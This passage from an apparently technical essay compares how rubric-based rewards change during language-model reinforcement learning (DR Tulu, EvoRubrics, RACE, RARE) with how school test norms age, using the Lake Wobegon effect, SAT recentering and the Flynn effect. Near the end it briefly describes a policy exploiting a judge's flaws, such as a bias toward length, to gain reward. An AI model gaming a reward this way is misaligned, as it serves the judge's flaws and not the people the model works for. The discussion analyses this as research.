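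Human labellers may face a similar situation as a policy improves and serious errors become rare. If they get no feedback, they might begin to count minor flaws as errors and so hold the policy to a stricter standard, while feedback might lead them to overlook real errors. Of these experiments, the closest to grading text is by Levari and colleagues, who asked people to approve or reject 240 research proposals. As unethical proposals became rarer, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones. But a short proposal is much simpler than a language model's long answer, and none of the experiments measured how much such shifts would change a reward.

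### Criteria that change during grading

People may also discover their criteria only by reading answers. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Who Validates the Validators?*, a study of nine industry practitioners using EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks for a model's outputs. EvalGen suggests criteria, which the user can edit, and writes several candidate checks for each. Meanwhile, the user marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that agree best with those marks.

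Participants in one study needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also changed their criteria. This happened even to people who graded some outputs before writing any criteria, and some went back to change earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift" and conclude that nobody can fully settle the criteria before seeing the outputs.

The study was qualitative, so it gives no effect size. It also does not show whether, in a given revision, the practitioner had found a better description of what they had wanted all along or had started to want something else. Either way, grades from before and after the revision follow different criteria, and a reward model trained on both would learn a mixture. Regrading the earlier outputs, as some participants did, avoids this.

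### Model judges with one answer or two

Unlike a human marker, a language model judge with frozen weights can't adapt to earlier answers if each request contains the same instructions and only one answer. Its standard can still change if a provider updates the model, a developer edits the rubric or a request contains several answers.

A written rubric doesn't fully determine a standard either, because the judge has to interpret it. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, tested two sets of generated rubrics on JudgeBench, which measures whether a judge can pick the correct answer from a pair. With a small judge, Qwen3-1.7B, the two sets reached average accuracies of 32.2 and 35.0 per cent. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, they reached 57.9 and 62.2 per cent. Changing the judge therefore made about six times as much difference as changing the rubrics.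 (Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the small judge probably gave many pairs equal scores.)

When a judge scores one answer at a time, each score doesn't depend on competing answers, but the scores can bunch together, as they did in ArenaRL. Showing the judge two answers makes small differences easier to see, but their order can affect the verdict. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used both methods to compare two policies trained to write video scripts, one with fixed rubrics and the other with rubrics that changed during training.

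GPT-5.4 first scored each script alone on twelve fixed criteria, for a maximum of 24 points. The policy trained on changing rubrics led by 3.8 points on a scale of 100, or less than one point out of 24. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 then compared pairs of scripts on 596 requests, and both preferred the same policy for all three types of video. Swapping the order of the scripts changed fewer than 20 per cent of their verdicts.

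Human raters agreed with the models. Five doctoral students compared 60 pairs, with three ratings for each. The majority preferred the policy trained on changing rubrics in 38 pairs and the other policy in 13, with nine ties or split votes. Counting each of those nine as half a win gives a preference score of 70.8 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 60.0 to 80.8. Single-answer and pairwise judging favoured the same policy. The difference looked much larger in the pairwise results, but a win rate of 71 per cent can come from many small improvements.

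### Writing new criteria from current answers

Several recent methods change the rubric on purpose. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write long, cited answers to research questions. They wanted criteria that used information found during the searches and addressed faults nobody had foreseen.

Before training, the program searches the web for each question and gives the results to a language model, GPT-4.1, which writes initial criteria that stay in the rubric throughout training. At each training step, the policy writes several answers to the question. GPT-4.1 receives all of them, along with their search results and the existing rubric, and looks for differences between the better and worse answers that the rubric doesn't cover. Its instructions are to "focus ONLY on criteria meaningfully separating quality levels"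 and to write at most five new ones, which can be positive (describing a strength) or negative (describing a fault).

A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, scores every answer on every criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1. The program adds up the weighted scores, divides by the total positive weight and updates the policy with a version of GRPO. It then removes any added criterion on which all the answers scored the same. Of the other added criteria, it keeps only those with the largest standard deviations in scores for the next time the question comes up.

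This rule favours criteria that divide the current answers evenly. If four of eight answers meet a criterion and four fail it, the standard deviation is 0.5. If only one answer fails, it is 0.33, even if that failure is the most serious fault in the group. The rule also removes an added criterion that every answer fails, although that criterion may describe what the policy still has to learn.

Shao and colleagues show the benefit of new criteria in a small experiment with a single request, for a survey paper on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Some answers unexpectedly contained Python code. The program added negative criteria against irrelevant code, and such answers became less common than in training with a fixed rubric that didn't mention code.

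In the main experiments, training with only the initial criteria lowered the average score on three benchmarks by up to two points, and the gap grew as training went on. This is a modest share of the total gain from the complete reinforcement learning stage, which raised the average over four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. Scores improved even without a stronger judge. After 1,000 steps, the average had risen by 4.4 points when Qwen3-8B, the model from which training started, served as both judge and rubric writer, compared with 5.7 points when the GPT models did.

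### Rewarding rubrics for spreading scores apart

*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also trains the rubric generator. The policy and the rubric generator share one base model, with a small set of extra weights for each role. For every question, the policy writes M answers and the generator writes N rubrics. A judge scores each answer under each rubric, giving M × N scores. An answer's reward is its average score across the rubrics.

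The generator's reward for a rubric is the average of four numbers. The first is the standard deviation of the scores that the rubric gives to the M answers:

$$r_j^{\mathrm{disc}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(S_{i,j}-\bar S_j\big)^2}$$

Here $S_{i,j}$ is the score of answer i under rubric j, and $\bar S_j$ is that rubric's average score. The second number measures how much the rubric's criteria differ in meaning. The third is a judge's rating, from 0 to 1, of how closely the rubric resembles one written before training. For the fourth, the policy revises its answers using the new rubric, and the program measures how much their scores improve under the pre-written rubric.

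The first number rises as a rubric's scores spread out, whether or not the better answers score higher. If a rubric gives four answers scores of 0, 0, 1 and 1, reversing all four scores leaves the standard deviation at 0.5. Only the third and fourth numbers tie the rubric to an outside standard, and the generator can make up for lower values of these by spreading the scores further apart. A rubric that scores the answers 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8 has a standard deviation of only 0.07. Switching to the rubric with a standard deviation of 0.5 would increase the generator's reward even if similarity to the pre-written rubric fell from 0.8 to 0.4, provided the other two numbers stayed the same.

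Ding and colleagues also tested a self-supervised version without the pre-written rubrics. It drops the third number and uses the new rubric to measure the improvement after revision. The table compares both versions with training on the pre-written rubrics alone, which stay fixed. All three started from the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B in the second row. HealthBench and RaR-Medicine test medical answers, MT-Bench tests general conversation (scored from 1 to 10), and FollowBench tests whether a model satisfies every constraint in an instruction.

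| Model | HealthBench (%) | RaR-Medicine (%) | MT-Bench, first turn | FollowBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-4B | 22.5 | 56.0 | 7.82 | 47.8 |
| After fine-tuning | 23.8 | 45.7 | 7.50 | 38.8 |
| Fixed pre-written rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 | 6.04 | 32.5 |
| EvoRubrics, self-supervised | 34.0 | 41.7 | 6.55 | 34.5 |
| EvoRubrics, anchored | 36.6 | 60.5 | 7.74 | 53.9 |

The self-supervised version gained ten points on HealthBench, which supplied the training questions, but ended below its starting point on the other three tests. The anchored version improved on all four. Without an anchor, the generator's accuracy at identifying the better of two answers on RubricBench rose from 28.8 to 53.8 per cent for safety questions but fell from 54.0 to 45.2 per cent for instruction following. Ding and colleagues attribute the safety gain to the emphasis on safety in the medical training data.

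The lead over fixed rubrics is weaker evidence that criteria need to change. When the researchers froze the generator, so that it kept writing rubrics but never adapted to the policy, the method still beat fixed pre-written rubrics, although it did worse than the full version. So some of the gain comes from having the model write several rubrics for each question, even if it never learns to write harder ones. With the larger Qwen3-8B, the anchored version's lead over fixed rubrics on HealthBench shrank from 8.9 to 3.9 points. The researchers ran each experiment only once.

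### Replacing criteria that every answer meets

RARE, the method behind the video scripts, can change its criteria during training. For each request, the policy writes eight scripts and a judge scores them on three to eight criteria. The program may replace a criterion only if all eight scripts get full marks on it, because it then no longer distinguishes between them. GPT-5.4 compares the scripts and writes up to three replacements, each worth the same number of points as the criterion it replaces. The judge scores the same scripts on the new criteria before the policy learns from them. Criteria that every script fails stay in the rubric, because they may describe something the policy has not yet learned.

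In one example, all eight scripts included the elements the user had asked for. The replacement criterion was whether the ending explained the earlier clues. One script still received full marks, but another received none because its ghost turned out to be a fear of failure, which didn't explain the supernatural events.

Tian and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with several kinds of rubric and averaged the results over four runs. The scores below are out of 100 and come from the twelve fixed criteria.

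| Training rubric | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 63.7 |
| Fixed, separate for each request | 72.0 |
| DR Tulu's method, adapted to scripts | 70.4 |
| RARE, new criteria describe strengths | 74.0 |
| RARE, new criteria describe strengths or flaws | 74.6 |
| RARE, new criteria describe flaws | 75.8 |

Changing the rubric doesn't always help, since the adapted version of DR Tulu's method did worse than fixed rubrics. Criteria that described flaws worked best, and in 78 per cent of cases they separated scripts that had previously tied. Part of this separation may come from how the judge scored the scripts. The number of requests implies that the judge normally received one script at a time, but it received all eight together when scoring them against replacement criteria, which may have made it more sensitive to small differences.

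A separate experiment gives cleaner evidence that new criteria can help. It used one rubric for all requests of a given video type. The researchers made two copies of a partly trained policy and trained one with the old rubric and the other with a revised one, using the same data in the same order. The copy with the revised rubric led by 0.12 points on average after five steps and by 0.79 after 20.

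Replacing a criterion can also weaken the ones that remain, even though their scores stay the same. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total reward, which usually rises when responses differ on the new criterion. If the new criterion varies as much as all the others combined and is unrelated to them, the standard deviation grows by a factor of 1.41, and differences on the remaining criteria count for 71 per cent as much as before.

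### Deciding when to update

In RACE, a method from Chen and colleagues, a single model (Qwen3-8B) alternates between learning to answer and learning to write rubrics, while a frozen judge scores the answers. EvoLM, an earlier method, switches between the two tasks every 50 steps. RACE instead switches to rubric writing when too many groups of answers have rewards that are high and nearly equal within each group. It switches back when the reward for writing rubrics stops improving.

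Answers can receive equal rewards because the rubric misses their differences or because there are hardly any differences to find. RACE therefore checks how much the answers differ in wording and meaning. If they are nearly identical, it skips the group. If they differ, it blames the rubric and stores the highest- and lowest-scoring answers for the next round of rubric training. The generator then earns a reward for widening the gap between them:

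$$\text{reward} = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{m_{\text{new}}}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\,0.05)},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

Here $m_{\text{old}}$ and $m_{\text{new}}$ are the score gaps between the two answers under the old and new rubrics, and clipping limits the result to between −1 and 1. The old rubric determines which answer should win, even though the program has just found that it barely separates them. If the old rubric slightly favoured the longer answer, a new rubric gets a higher reward for favouring length more strongly. If the old rubric scored the answers equally, a fixed tie-breaking rule picks the winner, and the reward mostly adds noise.

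RACE averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for EvoLM. The timing of the switches seems to matter, because with the other parts of RACE unchanged, switching every 50 steps gave 71.3 and switching at random gave 71.4. Adapting the rubrics was not enough by itself, since three earlier methods that did so scored between 68.6 and 71.3, while four sets of static rubrics scored between 70.1 and 71.1.

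RACE also adjusts the share of saturated groups that triggers a rubric rewrite, so that periods of policy training last about 25 steps. If they run longer, it lowers the required share. A rewrite therefore doesn't mean that the policy has reached any fixed level of quality.

### Items that everyone passes

DR Tulu and RARE both remove criteria that no longer produce differences in scores. Builders of norm-referenced tests likewise remove very easy items, because these don't help to rank people. Popham and Husek argued in 1969 that a criterion-referenced test should keep an item that represents an important part of the domain, even when everyone answers it correctly. If every student gets full marks after good teaching, the result may show that they all learned the material.

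Livingston (1980), in *Comments on criterion-referenced testing*, noted that testers had by then reached several different answers to some of the questions the two had raised. Woodson, in *The Issue of Item and Test Variance for Criterion-Referenced Tests*, rejects the claim that criterion-referenced tests can do without variation in scores, because that claim relies on judging items by the results of a particular sample. An item that everyone in one class passes may still separate people in the wider population the test is meant for.

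Woodson's distinction between a sample and a population matters for rubrics because a group of answers is a very small sample. If the policy meets a criterion 95 per cent of the time, all eight answers in a group will meet it 66 per cent of the time. When they do, the program will treat the criterion as no longer useful for training, yet a third of later groups will contain at least one failure that would have been penalised. Tian and colleagues measured a related error by looking at random subsets of their groups of eight. In subsets of four answers, 13 per cent of the apparent cases of full marks were false, because an answer outside the subset had scored lower. In subsets of six, 5 per cent were false.

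A reward, unlike a test, has to show the algorithm which answers to reinforce. A criterion that all eight answers meet can't do this, because it adds a constant that cancels within the group. This is a reason to add new criteria, but not to delete old ones. Keeping the old criterion beside its replacement would raise the maximum score, but dividing by the standard deviation removes the change of scale, so the group's advantages would be the same as if it had been deleted. Deleting it saves the judge some time but removes a safeguard in later groups.

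In the sky example, the earlier rubric gave 3 points for scattering, 2 for sunsets and 1 for not claiming that the sky reflects the sea. Suppose all the current answers avoid that claim, so the program replaces the criterion with one that gives a point for a vivid image. Later, the policy writes a complete answer that adds the image of the sky as a mirror of the sea and presents it as part of the explanation. The new rubric gives this answer 6 out of 6 and gives an equally complete answer without the image 5. The old rubric would have given them 5 and 6, so training now reinforces the error that the old criterion penalised.

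### Does the old behaviour last?

The most direct evidence comes from RARE, in which Tian and colleagues followed 940 cases where the program had replaced criteria during the first of two passes through the data. At the end of each pass, they sampled eight new scripts for each request and scored them on both the old and new criteria.

| Time of measurement | Groups in which all eight scripts got full marks on the old criteria (%) | Individual scripts with full marks (%) | Mean score on the old criteria |
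|---|---|---|---|
| When the program replaced the criteria | 100 | 100 | 1.000 |
| End of first pass | 56.0 | 86.6 | 0.943 |
| End of training | 66.3 | 90.4 | 0.957 |

Much of the drop from 100 to 56 per cent may come from how the program selected the cases rather than from forgetting. The program replaced a criterion only when all eight scripts met it. A policy with a constant 90 per cent chance of meeting a criterion would do so in all eight scripts 43 per cent of the time. The policy therefore probably never met the criteria as reliably as the first row suggests.

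Scores on the old criteria rose between the first and second passes even though those criteria no longer earned any reward, which is evidence against steady forgetting. The new criteria may have helped to preserve the old behaviour, since a script can hardly explain its clues without including them. But about one script in ten still fell short of full marks on the old criteria at the end. Tian and colleagues had no comparison run that kept the old criteria alongside the new ones, which might have ended with fewer failures.

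In the fixed evaluation for 2D animation, the policy trained on flaw-based replacements scored 100 per cent for including the requested content, against 97.5 per cent for the policy that kept its original rubric. Dropping individual criteria did not damage this general skill, but the measure is too broad to show whether the policy still met each specific requirement.

DR Tulu limits the risk by keeping its initial criteria permanently, but it can delete the criteria it adds later. For example, a negative criterion may stop the policy from inserting Python code. Once none of the sampled answers contains code, they all get the same score on that criterion, so the program deletes it. If the code comes back, GPT-4.1 has to detect the fault and write the criterion again.

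Training two copies of a partly trained policy could directly test the effect of keeping the old criteria. One copy would train on the new criteria alone, and the other on both the old and new criteria. Scoring fresh answers from both copies on the old criteria would then separate the effect of deleting those criteria from chance variation in the original sample.

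## What happens to test norms as they age and are replaced?

Publishers of school tests also have to decide how long to keep an old standard, which in their case is a population of pupils. Their experience shows the strengths and weaknesses of keeping a fixed comparison group for several years.

### How publishers set norms

A publisher gives a new test to a norm group of pupils and uses their scores to build a table that converts raw scores to percentiles. Schools may use the same table for years. A pupil who scores at the 60th percentile in the sixth year has beaten 60 per cent of the norm group, but not necessarily 60 per cent of current pupils. The table works like the stored scores of a frozen reference model.

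In the 1980s most publishers replaced their norms every five to seven years, according to *Normed Tests Skewed To Find Most Pupils ‘Above Average’* (Rothman, 1987). Testing officials said that new norms every year would cost millions of dollars and make progress harder to see.

When a test gets new norms, the score needed to reach a given percentile can rise or fall. Riverside Assessments' *Grades K–8 Comparison of 2020 and 2025 Norms* (2025) covers easyCBM, a set of reading and mathematics tests whose norms change every five years. One test counts the words a child reads correctly from a passage in a minute. In the autumn of third grade, the median fell from 84 to 74, so a child who reads 74 words moved from the 40th to the 50th percentile without reading any better. In the spring of sixth grade, the median rose from 148 to 162, so a child who reads 148 words dropped from the 50th percentile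 to about the 41st.

### Every state above average

John Jacob Cannell, a physician in West Virginia, noticed that his state's third-graders scored at the 65th percentile on a national test and its sixth-graders at the 62nd. West Virginia had the second-lowest income per person in the country and the third-lowest scores on the ACT, a college entrance test, so Cannell wondered which states could be below average.

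In *Nationally Normed Elementary Achievement Testing in America's Public Schools*, Cannell (1987) reported a survey of all 50 states. All 32 states that tested elementary pupils statewide scored above the national norm, apart from an occasional grade or subject. In the other 18, where districts ran their own testing, Cannell's group telephoned the largest districts and found a majority above the norm in every state. Of the 3,503 districts with results, 2,857 (82 per cent) were above it. Commentators named this the Lake Wobegon effect, after a radio show's fictional town where "all the children are above average".

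Cannell's better-known figure, that 90 per cent of districts are above average, is an extrapolation, because the data came mostly from southern states and Cannell expected richer states to do better. Even with accurate, current norms, more than half of all districts can be above average. If one city with half the country's pupils scores below the norm and nine small districts score above it, nine districts in ten are above average. The result for states is harder to explain, because if more than half the pupils in every state beat the national median, so do more than half the pupils in the country. That is impossible unless the median comes from another population.

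Education Week (1988) reported that a study by the Southern Regional Education Board supported Cannell's findings. In a second survey, Cannell found 48 states above the norm. The exceptions were Louisiana and Arizona, which had recently started using new tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Educators Help Students Cheat on Tests, Study Charges*.

### Old norms and real gains

Publishers replied that pupils had improved since the norm groups took the tests. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution and the average has risen by d standard deviations since the norming. The percentile of today's average pupil on the old norms is then

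$$100\,\Phi(d)$$

where Φ(d) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below d. The same formula gives the percentage of today's pupils who beat the old median.

CTB/McGraw-Hill, which published two of the six main tests, reported that scores on its California Achievement Test rose by 10.1 percentile points in reading and 10.8 in mathematics between 1978 and 1985 (Education Week, 1988). A rise from the 50th to the 60th percentile corresponds to a d of about 0.26.

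Gains of this size would explain much of West Virginia's results. The state used another test from the same publisher, with norms from 1981. If pupils across the country had improved at the same rate for six years, current norms would still have put West Virginia's pupils above average, but its third-graders would have been at about the 57th percentile instead of the 65th, and its sixth-graders at about the 53rd instead of the 62nd.

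Cannell's best evidence against this explanation came from tests with new norms. The publisher of the Metropolitan Achievement Test normed its sixth edition in 1984–85, and schools first used it the following year. Arkansas and Oklahoma, which ranked low on other measures, scored at about the 60th percentile in that first year. A year of improvement could hardly have raised their scores that much. Cannell suspected that the norms had been too easy from the start, partly because norm groups had no special preparation and included more special education pupils than schools later tested.

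A fall in scores after a change of test is weaker evidence of teaching to the test, because newer norms can also lower scores. When Washington, D.C. switched from a 17-year-old edition to a five-year-old one in 1986, its elementary scores dropped by 20 percentile points. Cannell took such drops as a sign that teachers had been teaching the old questions. But the new norms were 12 years more recent, and at the publisher's rate of improvement, this alone would move a pupil from the 67th percentile to the 50th. That rate may not hold for the 1970s, so we can't tell from the drop how much each cause contributed.

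To check whether the gains were real, Linn, Graue and Sanders (1990), in *Comparing State and District Test Results to National Norms*, used the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a secure federal test that is given to samples of pupils and that schools had no opportunity to prepare for. According to Shepard's summary in *Will National Tests Improve Student Learning?*, state and district scores had risen faster than the National Assessment could confirm. Another summary, by a group that included Linn and Shepard, calls the gains of the late 1980s "partially spurious". Linn (2001), in *Assessments and Accountability*, later listed explanations for such inflated gains, including old norms, repeated use of the same test forms, the exclusion of some pupils, and teaching narrowly focused on the tested skills and question types.

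### Giving the old test again

One experiment came close to separating the effect of old norms from the effect of teaching to the test. In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) studied third-graders in a large, poor, unnamed urban district. The district used a commercial test, which they call Test C, until 1986, then switched to Test B, whose norms were seven years newer. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C again, to 840 pupils in 36 schools.

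The scores below are grade equivalents for mathematics, which express performance as a grade and a month of the school year. A third-grader at the national median in the seventh month would score 3.7.

| Test | Year | Norms | Median school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test C, last year of use | 1986 | Older | 4.25 |
| Test B, first year of use | 1987 | Newer | 3.7 |
| Test B, fourth year of use | 1990 | Newer | 4.3 |
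| Test C, given again | 1990 | Older | 3.83 |
| Test C, same results converted | 1990 | Newer | 3.7 |

The last two rows show the effect of the norms alone. Converting the same answers to newer norms lowers the score by a month or two, which is roughly a quarter of the drop between 1986 and 1987. Most of the rest probably came from the unfamiliar test.

By 1990, Test B scores had returned to their 1986 level, but the same district's results on Test C had fallen by about four months. The two tests had norms of nearly the same age, yet the median school scored six months higher on Test B, which its teachers knew. Almost all the apparent recovery was therefore specific to Test B.

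The researchers also gave some pupils a parallel form of Test B, with different questions of the same kind. Scores stayed within a month of the official results. Leaked questions would normally have produced a larger gap, although practice from the first test may have hidden part of it. The pupils seem to have learned the kinds of questions on Test B rather than its specific questions. Shepard likewise attributes most inflation to extensive practice in the test's format, not to blatant cheating.

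The results in reading, however, were less clear. The median school's score fell by eight months when the district changed tests and had recovered only one month by 1990, when its scores on Tests B and C were about the same. Preparation for a particular test doesn't always produce large gains on it, even under similar pressure.

### The dispute over stakes and security

Many researchers concluded that high stakes had inflated the scores. Phelps (2010), in *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, accepts that inflation occurred but blames lax security. Schools often bought these tests themselves, gave them without outside supervision and reused the questions. Almost none of the tests had legal consequences for pupils or teachers. States that also had a graduation exam with real consequences usually guarded that exam more closely.

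Part of the disagreement comes from the definition of high stakes. Shepard counts political pressure and media attention, so a test that puts a district on the front page has high stakes. Phelps requires important, direct consequences, such as the loss of a diploma or a job, though a superintendent might want good headlines even without them.

Phelps also tested the claim on data from Cannell's second survey. He measured a state's inflation as its points above the 50th percentile minus its lead over the country on the National Assessment. Wisconsin, for example, scored 20.3 points above the norm and led the country by 14 points on the National Assessment, so its inflation was 6.3 points. Inflation averaged 11.4 points in 13 states with a high-stakes test somewhere in their system and 8.2 points in 12 states without one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

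A regression on the 20 states with complete data reversed the relationship. States with high-stakes testing had 6.5 points less inflation, holding general achievement, security and question rotation constant, although this result also fell short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.085). Phelps rejects the high-stakes hypothesis on this basis, but the regression doesn't support the security explanation either. Tighter security was associated with slightly more inflation, 0.85 points per level, which was indistinguishable from zero. Phelps concedes that some states may have described the security of a different test.

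The strongest predictor in the regression was a low score on the National Assessment, which Phelps reads as evidence that administrators in weak states inflated results to compensate. The inflation measure could produce this pattern by itself, because it subtracts the National Assessment score from the commercial test score. Inflation therefore appears higher in weak states whenever the two scores don't rise together point for point. The estimated coefficient of −0.55 means that each extra point on the National Assessment went with only 0.45 more points on the commercial test. Two tests with different content could easily differ that much without any cheating.

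Phelps also objects to the experiment by Koretz and colleagues because the district and tests are secret, nobody can repeat the work, and schools may have changed their curriculum between 1986 and 1990 for good reasons. A curriculum change could explain why pupils got worse at Test C, and this is a fair reason to limit the use of the word "inflation". But it doesn't justify the claim that a high percentile on Test B showed high achievement in mathematics as a whole.

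### Recentering the SAT

The SAT, a test for college applicants, had kept its scale much longer than the elementary tests kept their norms. Its 200-to-800 scale dated from 1941, when the average score of about 10,000 test takers was set at 500. The College Board, which owns the SAT, converted scores from each later edition to this scale so that they could be compared across years.

The population of test-takers changed greatly in the following half-century. By 1994 the average was 424 on the verbal section and 478 in mathematics (Education Week, 1994). A student with a verbal score of 450 was above average but might easily think otherwise, because the middle of the scale was 500.

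In April 1995 the College Board moved the SAT averages back to about 500. It used a new reference group of students who had taken any of 35 editions of the test between October 1988 and June 1990, according to *The Recentering of SAT Scales and Its Effects on Score Distributions* (Dorans, 2002). The table gives the 1995 averages on both scales, with old-scale figures from Education Week (1995) and new-scale figures from the College Board (2001).

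| Scale | Verbal | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 scale | 428 | 482 |
| Recentered scale | 504 | 506 |
| Difference | 76 | 24 |

Anyone who compared 428 with 504 would wrongly conclude that verbal skills had improved hugely. The College Board avoided this by also converting the averages of earlier years. The converted series showed nearly the same trend as the original. Since 1994, verbal scores had risen by five points on both scales, and mathematics scores had risen by three points on the old scale and two on the new.

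The new scale did hide one comparison. On the old scale, the verbal average was 54 points below the mathematics average, which meant that students had fallen further behind the 1941 group in verbal skills. On the new scale, the gap was two points. The education historian Diane Ravitch objected that weak verbal performance now looked the same as good performance in mathematics (Education Week, 1996). Donald Stewart, the College Board's president, replied that scores should reflect the current college-going population. But neither scale could show whether students were better at mathematics or at reading in any absolute sense, because each section's midpoint was based on a population's scores.

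### The Flynn effect

IQ tests use norms in a similar way. Publishers set the average of the norm group at 100 and the standard deviation at 15. In 1984 the political scientist James Flynn compared the scores of people who had taken two IQ tests with norms from different years. They usually scored higher on the test with the older norms. Flynn calculated that Americans had gained nearly 14 points between 1932 and 1978, or about 0.3 points a year. This rise is now called the Flynn effect. Flynn doubted that it reflected an equal rise in intelligence, but whatever its cause, the rise makes old norms easier to beat.

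At that rate, norms that are 20 years old overstate a person's standing by about six points. Someone who scores 73 on them would score about 67 on new norms for the same performance. This matters because a diagnosis of intellectual disability has traditionally required an IQ of about 70 or below, along with difficulties in everyday life.

If scores are normally distributed, 2.3 per cent of people score below 70 with current norms, compared with 0.8 per cent with norms that are six points out of date. A publisher that replaces its norms can therefore almost triple the number of people below the cut score, although nobody's abilities have changed.

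Kanaya, Scullin and Ceci looked for this effect in the records of American special education pupils (*The Flynn Effect and U.S. Policies*, 2003). Pupils near the cut score for intellectual disability lost an average of 5.6 points when psychologists retested them on a newly normed test, and they were more likely to be diagnosed than similar pupils who retook the old test. The diagnosis can determine whether someone gets special education or disability benefits. In the United States it can also determine whether a convicted murderer may be executed, because the Supreme Court barred the execution of people with intellectual disability in 2002. Courts have disagreed about whether to correct a defendant's IQ for the age of the norms.

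### Old or new norms

Cannell wanted publishers to compute averages from current test-takers every year. Chester Finn, then an assistant secretary in the US Department of Education, compared this to redefining the pound whenever one gains weight, so that "you are always 162 pounds". A policy scored against its own current answers has the same problem, since its average percentile is always 50, even if its answers improve.

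Old norms avoid this problem but become less informative about current standing. They also lose discrimination, the ability to separate people whose performance differs. If most pupils have moved to the upper end of the old distribution, the same difference in performance produces a smaller difference in percentile. Under the normal model, two pupils near the current average whose scores differ by a tenth of a standard deviation are 4.0 percentile points apart on fresh norms. If the average has risen by 0.26 standard deviations, as the publisher estimated for seven years, they are 3.9 points apart on the old norms. Loss of discrimination was a minor problem for the elementary tests, whose old norms mainly misled people about pupils' level.

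Testers can reduce the conflict by reporting both a score on a fixed scale and a percentile. The SAT's fixed scale allowed comparisons over time, while separate percentiles could show how a student compared with current applicants. MAP Growth, a school test by the non-profit NWEA, also reports both. *Same scale, new reference* explains that NWEA kept the scale when it updated the percentiles in 2025. Because achievement had declined since 2020, the same score now generally earns a higher percentile. A school that reported only percentiles could mistake the higher percentiles for progress.

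### From pupils to reference models

A frozen reference model ages much faster than a norm group. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the ideal policy from the earlier calculation has half of its answers above the reference model's 93rd percentile. If the reference model's raw rewards are normally distributed, the median reward rises by almost 1.5 standard deviations in one training run. Two answers that differ by a tenth of a standard deviation are then only 1.3 percentile points apart near the policy's new median, compared with 4.0 near the reference model's median. At the ceiling of a fixed percentile reward, the difference disappears.

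Schools report score levels to parents, but training depends only on the gaps between the scores of answers to the same prompt, so a high average score does no harm in itself. Developers refresh the reference population to restore those gaps.

Refreshing the reference set lowers the percentile of an unchanged answer, just as new IQ norms lower the score for an unchanged test performance, so any fixed percentile cutoff becomes stricter. In the sky example, a filter that accepted answers at or above 0.70 would have passed answer B at the start of training and rejected it later.

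The makeup of the comparison group matters for models too. Cannell complained that publishers compared prepared pupils with an unprepared norm group. If a policy can search the web and the reference model can't, the policy may win most comparisons before it has learned anything.

Developers have a clear advantage over test publishers because they can store the old reference answers and score any new answer against both the old and new sets, as long as the judge stays the same. They don't need to recruit a new national sample or estimate how two different tests correspond.

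The largest difference between school testing and model training is how directly the percentile shapes behaviour. In Cannell's schools, the pressure reached pupils only through administrators and teachers, yet pupils still learned habits suited to a particular test. A training algorithm changes the policy itself at every step in whatever direction raises the reward, even if that means exploiting flaws in the judge.

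When schools adopt new norms, they often adopt a new test too, which is why scores fell in Washington and in the district that Koretz and colleagues studied. The unfamiliar questions exposed some of the narrow preparation for the old test. Refreshing a reference model, by contrast, changes the comparison group but not the judge. Suppose the judge wrongly favours long answers. Against a frozen population, extra length stops earning reward once an answer beats every stored sample. After a refresh, the population contains the policy's own long answers, and only a still longer one can beat them all. The new norms help distinguish better answers from worse ones again, but they also give the policy a renewed incentive to exploit the judge's flaw.

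## How do examiners set a standard and keep it constant?

A percentile shows how a pupil compares with others but not whether the pupil knows enough. A board that licenses surgeons has to decide whether each candidate knows enough, so it needs a cut score. That score should also mean the same next year, when new candidates answer new questions. Examiners choose a cut score by judgement and keep its meaning constant mostly through statistics.

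Early examiners often based the pass mark on a norm. Cizek's *Setting Passing Scores* (1996), a teaching module for testers, gives the example of a pass mark one standard deviation below the average. If scores follow a normal distribution, this rule fails 16 per cent of candidates, however much they know. In 1954 Leo Nedelsky proposed setting the pass mark using only an instructor's judgement of adequate achievement, and called such a standard absolute. By the 1970s, such methods had largely displaced norm-based ones.

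### Judging the questions

The most widely used of these methods comes from a footnote that William Angoff published in 1971. A panel of experts first agrees on a description of a candidate who only just deserves to pass. Each expert then estimates, for every question, what percentage of these borderline candidates would answer correctly. The average of all the estimates is the cut score.

Cizek gives an example in which 13 judges rated ten questions in two rounds. Judges can normally compare their ratings with their colleagues' before giving final ones in the second round. The table shows the final estimates of four judges, in per cent, and the average of all 13.

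| Question | Judge 1 | Judge 4 | Judge 10 | Judge 13 | All 13 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 100 | 70 | 90 | 88.5 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 80 | 90 | 80.8 |
| 3 | 90 | 70 | 60 | 70 | 75.4 |
| 4 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 72.3 |
| 5 | 80 | 60 | 70 | 70 | 72.3 |
| 6 | 70 | 70 | 50 | 90 | 70.0 |
| 7 | 80 | 70 | 50 | 80 | 70.8 |
| 8 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 71.5 |
| 9 | 90 | 70 | 60 | 80 | 70.0 |
| 10 | 70 | 70 | 50 | 60 | 66.9 |
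| Average | 78 | 71 | 63 | 79 | 73.8 |

The cut score is 73.8 per cent, so a candidate needs eight correct answers out of ten. The judges' individual cut scores ranged from 57 to 82 per cent in the first round, and from 63 (judge 10) to 79 (judge 13) in the second. The range narrowed from 25 points to 16, while the average rose by only about one point.

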